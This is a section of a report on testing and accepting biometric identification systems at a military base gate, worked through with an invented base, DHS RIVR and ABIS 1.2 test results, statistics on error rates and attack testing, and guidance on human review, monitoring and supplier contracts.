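Neither the law nor the technical standards limit how many errors a military gate may make, so each force has to set its own limits and then test whether a product meets them. It makes sense to first justify the need, estimate the harm each error would cause and describe the likely attackers, because a force that starts with the tests may get precise results without knowing whether they are good enough. The force can then test the software on stored images, the device with volunteers and the whole system in operation, decide whether to keep it, and continue measuring its performance afterwards.

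This section illustrates each step with an invented base. Its main gate admits 1,500 pass holders in the busiest hour. Each shows a card and looks at a camera, and software compares the face with the one enrolled for that card. The gate also receives 400 visitors a day, 250 days a year, and software compares their faces with a watchlist of 5,000 records.

### Proving the need

*RAND warns security biometrics, digital ID can become tools for targeting* (Kimery, 2026) reports that the research institute RAND wants security agencies to justify their need for biometric identification before they acquire it. Afghanistan is a good argument for this. The Taliban inherited payroll and identity records that endangered the people in them. Better matching would not have made those people safer, because an accurate gallery is more useful than a poor one to whoever captures it.

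At the invented base, staff lose about 60 cards a year, and guards believe that about three people on the watchlist try to enter as visitors each year. A PIN would stop most strangers who find a card, without any biometrics. It would not stop a barred worker who returns under a new name, so the case for the watchlist search is stronger than the case for matching pass holders' faces. If the base still wants face matching, it can store each person's template on their own card, so that there is no central gallery of staff to steal.

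### Deriving the limits from traffic and staffing

When the camera rejects a pass holder, a guard checks the person by hand, which takes two minutes. One guard can do 30 checks an hour, but the base plans for 20 because people arrive in bunches. Since 1,500 people pass in the busiest hour, no more than 1.3 per cent of them may fail for any technical reason. The base could divide that total into 0.3 per cent for missing pictures, 0.5 per cent for false alarms from presentation attack detection (PAD) and 0.5 per cent for failed matches.

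When the system flags a visitor, soldiers take about 15 minutes to check the match with fingerprints and a call to the central database. The commander can spare half an hour a day for false alarms, enough for two among 400 visitors. The software therefore needs a false match rate (FMR) of about one in a million, according to the formula for large searches.

The number of listed people the gate can be allowed to miss depends on how much harm one of them could do inside and what other checks that person would face, not on traffic. If listed people made three attempts a year and the gate missed 5 per cent of them, one would get in about every seven years. If half of them wore disguises that worked half the time, nearly one a year would get in. The base therefore needs a separate miss rate for people who try to avoid recognition.

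| Error | What the base can bear | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Pass holder rejected for any technical reason | 20 of 1,500 in the busiest hour | 1.3% |
| Innocent visitor flagged | 2 of 400 a day | FPIR 0.5% |
| Listed visitor missed, without a disguise | One in about 7 years | FNIR 5% |
| Stranger accepted with a found card | Less than one in 100 years | FMR 0.01% |
| Stranger accepted with a found card and a fake | One in 100 tries, for each type of fake | IAPAR 1% |

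The fourth limit is easy to meet. Even if a stranger tried all 60 cards lost each year, an FMR of 0.01 per cent would lead to a false admission only about once in 170 years. A stranger who also brings a copy of the card owner's face is much more dangerous, so the base should spend more of its test budget on fakes than on ordinary false matches.

### Describing the attackers

A list of likely attackers helps testers decide what to try. For this gate it might include a thief with a found card and a photograph from social media, a barred worker using a new name, and a foreign intelligence service that has bought the same software. It should also include an insider who can enrol people or edit the watchlist, and a supplier's technician with remote access. For each, the base should record the attacker's money, time and knowledge, and how many tries they could make before a guard stepped in.

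This exercise may show that the identity document check is weaker than the camera. Visitors prove their names with these documents, and software is poor at checking them. Biometric Update's *DHS RIVR results suggest most ID document validation disastrously ineffective* reports that only one of seven products in a US government test met the target for stopping false documents. The base should therefore search every visitor's face or fingerprints, whatever name is on the document.

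### Testing the software on stored images

IDSL, the laboratory that staffs the US Department of Homeland Security's Maryland Test Facility, advised the state of Maryland to shortlist vendors from NIST's results, then test them on images, galleries and people like its own. Because suppliers update face recognition software often, the laboratory also recommended checking that the version on sale is the one that was tested.

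The hypothetical base would run photographs from its own gate cameras against a gallery of 5,000 and use the results to set the threshold. The number of photographs it needs depends on whether it wants to measure the error rate or only check that the rate is below the limit. According to *On the Reliability of Biometric Datasets* (2025), measuring an error rate of one in 1,000 to within 10 per cent of its true value takes about 370,000 comparisons. The number falls in proportion as the error rate rises, so an FPIR of 0.5 per cent would take about 74,000 searches. That many searches is practical with stored images, but with live volunteers the base can usually only check whether the error rate is below the limit.

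The organisation should also check file formats. After criticism from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), the Pentagon's biometrics agency began requiring proof of independent conformance testing before a device could send records to ABIS, according to GAO's *Defense Biometrics*.

### Testing the device with people

In a scenario test, volunteers use the real device in a mock-up of the place where it will work. *Robustness of Presentation Attack Detection in Remote Identity Validation Scenarios* (Howard, Plesh and colleagues, 2026) reports one such test. In September 2024, 634 paid volunteers photographed themselves with three models of phone, and the researchers ran the pictures through nine commercial PAD products. The vendors had set their products to reject about 1 per cent of genuine people, and the researchers allowed up to 3 per cent on the worst phone.

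In office light, with staff guiding the volunteers, seven of the nine products stayed within 3 per cent. When an app took the pictures without staff help, four did. In dim light, only one did. One product rejected almost nobody in office light, but in dim light it rejected 66 per cent of people on an iPhone and 4 per cent on a Samsung. A statistical model fitted to all the results predicts that a typical product with a rejection rate of 1.4 per cent in office light would reject 5.4 per cent in dim light. At the invented gate, that would send 81 people to the guard in the busiest hour instead of 21. If the busiest hour falls before sunrise in winter, a test in a bright hall in June would not show how many people the gate will reject in that hour.

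The same department runs a larger series, the Remote Identity Validation Rally (RIVR), which tests software that checks people's identities by phone. It sets two levels for each measure, a threshold that a product should reach and a stricter goal. The first phase tested how well products matched selfies to identity documents. It involved 1,632 volunteers, according to Mobile ID World's *DHS RIVR Tests Selfie Verification and Liveness Detection on Consumer Smartphones*. Biometric Update's *RIVR results show targeted selfie biometric spoof attacks divide the field* reports that ten of the 16 products met all the thresholds and five met all the goals.

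PAD did worse. Biometric Update's *RIVR results show biometric liveness detection effectiveness highly variable* describes tests of 12 passive products, which analyse an ordinary picture, and six active ones, which ask the user to do something. Eight of the passive products accepted enough genuine users, but only one stopped enough attacks. That product, from the American company Paravision, accepted 1.7 per cent of attacks, rejected under 0.5 per cent of genuine users and took 2.3 seconds.

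The best-balanced active product, from IDEMIA Public Security, accepted 3.3 per cent of attacks and rejected 4.8 per cent of genuine users. It met every RIVR threshold but would not suit the hypothetical gate. At that rejection rate, 72 people would have to go to the guard in the busiest hour, and the average transaction time of 23 seconds would require ten lanes. That time would hardly matter to a contractor applying for a pass at home.

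Error rates also varied significantly between phone models in RIVR's predecessor, according to Biometric Update's *Understanding the results of DHS S&T's RIVTD biometrics assessment*. Kimery (2026) reports in *DHS expands RIVR testing to deepfakes, AI-generated IDs* that DHS is now extending RIVR to deepfakes and AI-generated identity documents.

For its own test, the invented base might recruit 1,000 people, including manual workers, people in uniform headgear and members of local minorities. To show with 95 per cent confidence that fewer than 1.3 per cent fail, the base can accept at most seven failures. If the true failure rate were 1 per cent, about ten people would fail, and the product would probably not pass even though it meets the limit. The product therefore needs a true failure rate well below the limit, or the base needs to test more people.

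### How many attacks are enough

By the rule of 3, if none of n independent attacks succeeds, the true success rate is below about 3/n. Showing that a system meets the 1 per cent limit therefore takes about 300 attacks with each type of fake, or more if any succeed.

| Successful attacks | Upper bound after 300 tries | Tries needed to show a rate below 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% | 300 |
| 1 | 1.6% | 470 |
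| 2 | 2.1% | 630 |
| 3 | 2.6% | 770 |

The testers have to choose the number of tries beforehand. If they carry on after each success until the figures look good, the 95 per cent confidence level no longer holds.

An upper bound on the false accept rate that sounds low may still be too high if an attacker can make many tries. *Attacks and Countermeasures in Fingerprint Based Biometric Cryptosystems* (2013) gives an example with stolen, protected fingerprint templates. The rule of 3 could show only that the rate was no higher than about 0.06 per cent. At that rate, a computer trying one stranger's print after another would need less than four minutes to open a template.

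Repeated tries with one fake are not independent, so statisticians calculate an effective number of tries:

effective tries = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

where m is the number of tries with each fake and ρ measures how alike those tries turn out, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical. Suppose ρ is 0.5. With 10 fakes and 30 tries each, the 300 tries are worth about 19, and a perfect result shows only that the success rate is below about 15 per cent. With 150 fakes and two tries each, the 300 tries are worth 200, and the bound falls to 1.5 per cent. Making more fakes is therefore much more useful than pressing the same ones again. *Evaluation of direct attacks to fingerprint verification systems* (2022) uses a more refined model, which also allows for some people being easier to imitate than others.

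Even a large test of fakes is less conclusive than a test of ordinary accuracy. *Presentation Attack Detection for Iris Recognition* (2018) points out that nobody can draw a representative sample of fakes, because attackers can make them in so many ways, and that results depend heavily on the tester's skill. Under the 2017 edition of ISO/IEC 30107-3, a single success was enough to show that a type of fake works. For the invented base, that criterion is a better guide than an average. If one mask fools the system, the testers should find out why before they calculate a percentage.

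Expensive fakes are the hardest to test against. The base can print 150 photographs in an afternoon but may be able to afford only ten realistic masks. Even if all ten fail, as many as a quarter of such masks could still fool the system. The base therefore cannot prove that it meets the 1 per cent limit for masks, and has to rely on a guard who watches the lane.

### Independent attack teams

The base needs testers who try to get in by any route open to the attackers on its list, including the enrolment office, the network and the guard, because a fixed set of fakes does not cover everything a determined opponent might try. The testers should not work for the supplier or for the office that wants to buy the system. They need enough time, a copy of the software, and written rules that keep them from endangering anyone or taking real records.

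The attack team in DARPA's SABER programme is meant to combine physical tricks and adversarial examples with hacking and electronic warfare, as a real enemy could. An army could test the biometric system at a gate in the same way.

Attacking the system twice helps. The team first works openly with the system's administrators to find as many weaknesses as possible, and later attacks without warning to learn whether anyone notices. In 2014, a US Army team spent five days trying to break into ABIS 1.2, an upgrade of the central database. Its administrators were not yet in place to defend it, according to DOT&E's *Department of Defense (DOD) Automated Biometric Identification System (ABIS) Version 1.2* (2015). The exercise therefore revealed weaknesses in the system but little about how well the administrators would defend it.

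### What the ABIS test found

That attack was part of the most detailed public test of a military biometric system in operation. By the end of 2013, four attempts to deploy the upgrade, ABIS 1.2, had failed, and each time the operators went back to the old version, according to Route Fifty's *DOD mulls future of troubled automated biometric ID system* (2014). In August 2013, ABIS 1.2 ran real operations for ten days. DOT&E's *DOD Automated Biometric Identification System (ABIS)* reports that Special Operations Command documented 31 high-priority faults and Central Command 11. Both commands then asked for formal operational tests before any further upgrade.

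For three weeks in August 2014, the old and new versions processed the same incoming records, but soldiers received only the old version's answers. In October, the new version took over for six days of testing. The table compares the two versions' answers from August.

| | Old version: match | Old version: no match |
|---|---|---|
| New version: match | 59,238 | 185 |
| New version: no match | 30 | 6,505 |

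The versions agreed on 99.7 per cent of records. This is good evidence that the upgrade did not make matching worse, but it does not show how accurate either version was. If both missed the same wanted man, his record is among the 6,505 on which they agreed. DOT&E explains that in a live system nobody knows for certain who each person is. The invented base can partly solve this by sending volunteers with known identities through the gate among the real visitors.

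When testers reviewed 107 watchlist hits, they found 17 discrepancies between the old and new versions, caused by the watchlists rather than the matching. The two versions had loaded their daily lists at different times, so the lists differed. Examiners also saw only one or two matches a day with unsolved latent prints, when they had expected about ten. The testers had not measured that rate, so they could not tell whether the upgrade was missing bomb-makers or the examiners had misjudged what was normal. Before retiring the old system, a force should decide which numbers would reveal a failure and record them.

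The test was also too short to show that the system was reliable. The Army required an average of 1,140 hours between serious failures. There were none in 664 hours, but a system that only just met the requirement would have had a good chance of the same result:

e^(−664/1,140) ≈ 0.56

The 27 days without a failure therefore gave only 44 per cent confidence. The testers would have needed 77 such days to reach 80 per cent.

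DOT&E judged ABIS 1.2 effective because it matched and shared records in time, but unsuitable for its operators, mainly because of poor training, awkward software and a weak help desk. An administrator had to deal with lesser faults every 39 hours on average. Security was worse, with 102 serious vulnerabilities and inadequate protection even against unsophisticated hackers. The report appeared in May 2015, seven months after the new version had taken over, which was too late to keep an insecure system out of service, though the findings could still guide repairs.

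### Trials by soldiers and special operations forces

The Army's trial of NXGBCC, the new collection kit, had a different purpose. Bortot reports that nine soldiers worked at six stations over two days, indoors and outdoors, first without a network link and then with one. Engineers helped them and collected suggestions, such as screen protectors and a reader for identity cards. This is a cheap way to improve a design, but it is weak evidence that the kit is easy to use. Even if all nine soldiers found it easy, more than a quarter of soldiers in general might not. Soldiers at a checkpoint will also have no engineers to help them. Slides about ABIS published by NIST (2021) describe the people who collect biometrics in the field as "overworked, under-trained" and often under life-threatening stress.

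Special Operations Command planned a more complete evaluation for 2026. Biometric Update's *USSOCOM maps future of battlefield identity intelligence, biometrics* describes a technical phase to test accuracy, then an operational phase to test usability, training and suitability in realistic conditions. The products include face recognition at up to 100 metres in any light, and software that identifies voices in noisy recordings. Vendors had to bring production models and demonstrate "statistical confidence", which should exclude hand-built prototypes that work only when their developers operate them. The command has published no results.

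| Programme | Who or what took part | Attacks included | Main public result |
|---|---|---|---|
| ABIS 1.2, 2014 | About 130,000 real submissions | Hacking | Effective, but unsuitable and insecure |
| NXGBCC trial, 2024 | Nine soldiers | None reported | Soldiers found it easy to use |
| RIVR, from 2025 | Commercial products and paid volunteers | Fakes and false documents | Large differences between products |
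| Special Operations Command, 2026 | Production models and operators | None announced | None published |
| SABER | Military AI systems, not biometric | Hacking, physical and AI attacks | None published |

None of these programmes is known to have tested a military biometric device with realistic users against both fakes and hackers. RIVR comes closest on testing against fakes and ABIS on operational testing, so a force that wants a complete assessment has to combine the two designs.

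### Human review and its failures

At the hypothetical gate, the system would raise about 500 false alarms a year and three correct ones, so about one alarm in 175 would be correct. Guards who repeatedly clear flagged visitors may stop looking carefully. In experiments published in 2014, Megan Papesh and Stephen Goldinger found that people checking pairs of photographs missed more mismatches when mismatches were rare. Letting them take a second look did not solve the problem.

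Reviewers also struggle with the look-alikes that good software selects. In 2015, David White and colleagues gave participants lists of candidates produced by passport software. With adult faces, participants made errors more than half the time. Passport officers who used the system every day did no better than students, but specially trained examiners were 20 percentage points more accurate. Practice alone is therefore not enough, so a base should test its guards as well as its cameras.

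The US Justice Department and the Department of Homeland Security advise police to treat a face match only as a lead and to review the top candidates by hand. Given White's results, manual review offers less protection than it seems to. Two reviewers working separately are better than one, and checking fingerprints at the gate is better still, provided the watchlist entry includes them. A base can also mix test cases into the alarms, such as one volunteer a week who has been added to the watchlist, to keep guards alert and to measure how many test cases they wrongly clear.

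Human review takes time, so forces want to reduce it. ABIS 1.2 cut the share of submissions that needed an examiner from 11 per cent to 1 per cent without losing consistency with the old version. The FBI moved more slowly with its own fingerprint system, recording examiners' decisions for five years until it could show that they had confirmed every ten-finger match above a certain score. It then accepted those matches without review, which removed about 25 per cent of the reviews, according to the National Research Council's *Biometric Recognition* (2010). The invented base could also stop reviewing clear non-matches once it has its own records.

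Soldiers also need to know when a review is under way. During the ABIS test, special operations handhelds did not show the yellow signal that meant an examiner was reviewing the case. A soldier who sees no signal may assume the person is clear.

### A second trait and a lost connection

The effect of adding a second trait depends on the rule for combining the two. If the gate stops anyone who matches on face or fingerprint, it will miss fewer listed people but raise more false alarms. Requiring a match on both almost eliminates false alarms, but a listed person can then get through by disguising either trait. The invented base would search faces first and check fingerprints only when the face search raises an alarm. This saves time but doesn't catch listed people whom the face search misses. To catch them, the base would have to fingerprint every visitor, perhaps only at random times or when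 the threat is high.

The gain from adding iris scans may also be smaller than a supplier suggests. In the first phase of the ABIS test, iris scans produced about 9,000 matches, but fingerprints had already resolved all but about 500 of them. Those 500 are still valuable if they include people with damaged fingertips. In another 158 cases, the iris and fingerprint results conflicted, and ABIS operators relied on the fingerprint. A force needs a rule for such conflicts before they occur.

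Before buying a system, the base should test it with the network disconnected. Pass holders should get in as usual if their templates are on their cards. To check visitors, the system needs a local copy of the watchlist, and the screen should show how old that copy is. The base also has to decide when the copy is too old to rely on. It might accept a list from yesterday, but require an escort for every visitor once the list is three days old.

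### Field it now or test it first?

There are serious arguments for fielding a system quickly. ABIS began in 2004 as a prototype for an urgent wartime need, and its first full version went into service in 2009 as a "quick reaction capability". During testing, soldiers keep using whatever they had before. Suppose guards at the invented base now miss 60 per cent of listed visitors and the new system would miss 5 per cent. A six-month delay would then let in about one more listed person. Real use also exposes faults that laboratory testers would not think to look for.

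But improving a system once it is in use depends on users' complaints, and users rarely complain about missed matches. Systems bought quickly can also stay in use for a long time. The Army's BAT-A was another quick reaction capability, and its devices stayed in combat zones for nearly 20 years, although their normal useful life is three to six years, according to Biometric Update's *US Army moves closer to fielding next-gen biometrics collection*. The justification RAND demands is hardest to provide in a hurry, and a gallery is hard to abolish once several agencies rely on it.

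A parallel run gives a force much of the benefit of both approaches. After the tests on stored images and volunteers, the invented base could install the system but leave the guards in charge for a month. With 400 visitors a day over 20 working days, the system would run 8,000 searches and should produce about 40 false alarms. An alarm would prompt a fingerprint check but would not justify detaining anyone. The trial needs an end date, after which the system must be removed if it does not meet its limits.

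The base can accept the system, reject it, or accept it with conditions. If one of the ten masks gets through but the system passes every other test, the base could accept it on condition that a guard watches each lane and steps in after two failed tries, and that the lanes close when no guard is available. If the system failed in dim light, the base could buy lamps and repeat that part of the test. If it flagged one ethnic group far more often than others, the base should choose different software.

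### Monitoring, updates and suppliers

At two false alarms a day, the gate should produce about ten in a five-day week. Random variation will usually keep the weekly number between 4 and 16. A week with 20 suggests that the lighting, the watchlist or the software has changed. A week with none is more worrying, because false alarms are the only regular sign that the search is working, and a week without any should happen by chance only about once in 22,000 weeks. Somebody may have loaded an empty list or disconnected a camera.

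The weekly volunteers directly test how often the gate misses people. If it recognises 60 different volunteers in a row, its miss rate for undisguised people is probably below 5 per cent. At one volunteer a week, this would take more than a year, so the base might send several a week at first.

A software update can change a system's error rates, so the base should keep its test photographs and recordings, run them through each new version before installing it, and compare the errors. If the update changes the template format or threshold, the base should run a full search test. Stored recordings cannot test a depth sensor or an infrared lamp, so the base also needs to keep some of its fakes and show them to the device again. Attackers' methods improve, so the base should repeat the attack test every year even if the software stays the same.

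The contract should require the supplier to report every change and give the base access to match scores and logs, including those for failures. It should also require the supplier to let independent testers attack the product and to repair what they find by a set deadline. Without these terms, the base could be unable to find out why the system fails to recognise people, as happened to US Customs and Border Protection with its border trial.

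A defence organisation should limit the vendor's access to the data in its biometric system. *DHS watchdog finds TSA lacked oversight of vendor access to passenger ID* (Kimery, 2026) reports on an audit of the US Transportation Security Administration, which screens airline passengers. The audit found that the vendor of the agency's checkpoint equipment could extract images of travellers' passports and driving licences without the agency's knowledge. The organisation also has to keep its own record of the weaknesses it finds. Biometric Update's *GAO warns federal AI procurement is repeating the same mistakes* describes how officials at the US emergency management agency told a vendor about weaknesses in a model but did not document what they had said, so their successors would have to discover the same weaknesses again.

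Finally, the base needs a fallback procedure for when people stop trusting the system. In the ABIS survey, only two of eight examiners said they were confident in the new version's results, even though these almost always agreed with the old version's. Users' trust may not match how well a system works, so the base should write down in advance which measurements would lead it to suspend the search and who would give the order.

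At the hypothetical gate, the fallback is a guard who compares each face with the photograph on the card and checks a list of cancelled passes. If each check takes 30 seconds, 1,500 people an hour would need 13 guards. The base probably does not have that many, so it would have to stagger the start of shifts or open the gate earlier. The guards should practise the fallback on an ordinary morning, with a few volunteers carrying other people's cards.
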